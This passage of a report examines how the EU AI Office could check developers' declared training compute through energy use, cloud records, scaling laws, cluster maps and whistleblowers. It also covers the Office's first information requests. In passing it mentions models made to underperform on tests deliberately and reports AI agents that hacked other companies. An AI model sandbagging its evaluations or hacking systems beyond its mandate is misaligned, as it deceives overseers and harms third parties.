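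A regulator can make a third estimate from electricity use. At an assumed 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 15.8 million chip-hours would use about 19 gigawatt-hours, of which pretraining would use about 6. If the company declared only pretraining, about 13 gigawatt-hours would be unaccounted for. But the company also supplies the energy figure, and may report it for the main run alone. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a provider's own numbers with each other cannot detect consistent fraud.

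### Cloud providers' records

Companies that rent out chips have more independent evidence. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what these companies record and how easily a customer could disguise its work:

| Record | Does the cloud provider have it? | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Whether a large run was possible, and the most compute it could have used | Hardly |
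| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | The kind of work and its size | Yes, but the work probably runs more slowly |
| Activity inside each machine | Some do | The same, more precisely | Yes, but the work probably runs more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Which model and data a run used | The provider normally can't see them |

Billing records would reveal the 4.5 million missing hours in the example. The company might then say that it spent them on experiments, which the Commission excludes. Traffic between machines could help test that claim, because generating text and training a model produce different patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. They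 also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean a false report to a regulator.

No such classifier can settle the case of the abandoned run, because a pretraining run produces the same patterns whether or not the released model reused its parameters. Heim and colleagues say that such details can't currently be checked without seeing the customer's confidential code or data. Secure hardware might one day let a customer prove a single fact about a run, such as which checkpoint it started from, without revealing the rest.

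A developer can also avoid this check by splitting its work between several cloud companies or using its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to chips that a company supplies to itself, but the company's records would then not be independent. The EU faces a further problem because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud company for records as proof of compliance. This would do little about dishonest developers, though it would suit an honest one just below the threshold.

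To find developers that declare nothing, both groups want cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent very large numbers of chips, much as banks do with their clients. The AI Office could then compare those customers with the companies that have notified it.

### Capability, clusters and insiders

A regulator can also test a model to see whether it performs better than its declared compute would suggest. Erben and colleagues propose using scaling laws in reverse to estimate pretraining compute from test results. This method needs no confidential information and works even for undeclared models.

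The method is too coarse to detect small omissions. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, leaving out the synthetic text (8.2 instead of 9.8) changes the expected prediction error by about 0.9%, and a fivefold understatement changes it by only about 8%. Better data or a better design can easily have as large an effect. An unexpectedly high score could come from learning from a strong teacher or from a more efficient way to train, so it is a reason to ask for the ledger, not evidence that the ledger is false. A low score doesn't prove honesty either, because a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on tests.

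A map of large clusters shows who could have trained a model above the threshold. Regulators could build one from company announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and from reports by chip sellers. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, which they would reserve for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud. The map might help a regulator find an undeclared teacher model, but it doesn't show how a company divided its chip time between activities.

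President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster a tenth of that size can reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days. A European map with the American minimum would therefore miss many clusters that could train a model above the European threshold.

Of the five checks, only whistleblowing can reveal what a run was really for. An engineer may know that the main run started from the "abandoned" parameters, or that text from a "failed" data experiment went into training. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches, and Erben and colleagues leave it to the authorities to decide whether providers' employees need more protection. Whistleblowing depends on someone knowing enough and being willing to speak, and few people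 in a large company see the whole account. A ledger would help, because a specific false entry is easier to recognise and report than a total that seems too low.

### What the AI Office has asked for so far

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of getting them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Office sent one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, asking how they complied with copyright rules. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who also named safety and copyright as the subjects.

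In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) repeated a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such cases.

This coverage, which runs to early December 2026, mentions no challenge to a compute figure. The Commission hasn't named the companies it wrote to, so it may have questioned a figure privately. It could start as it did with training data, by writing to companies that have published nothing. For compute, it would ask developers who haven't notified it, but whose chips or test results suggest a model near 10^25, to show what they left out of their count.
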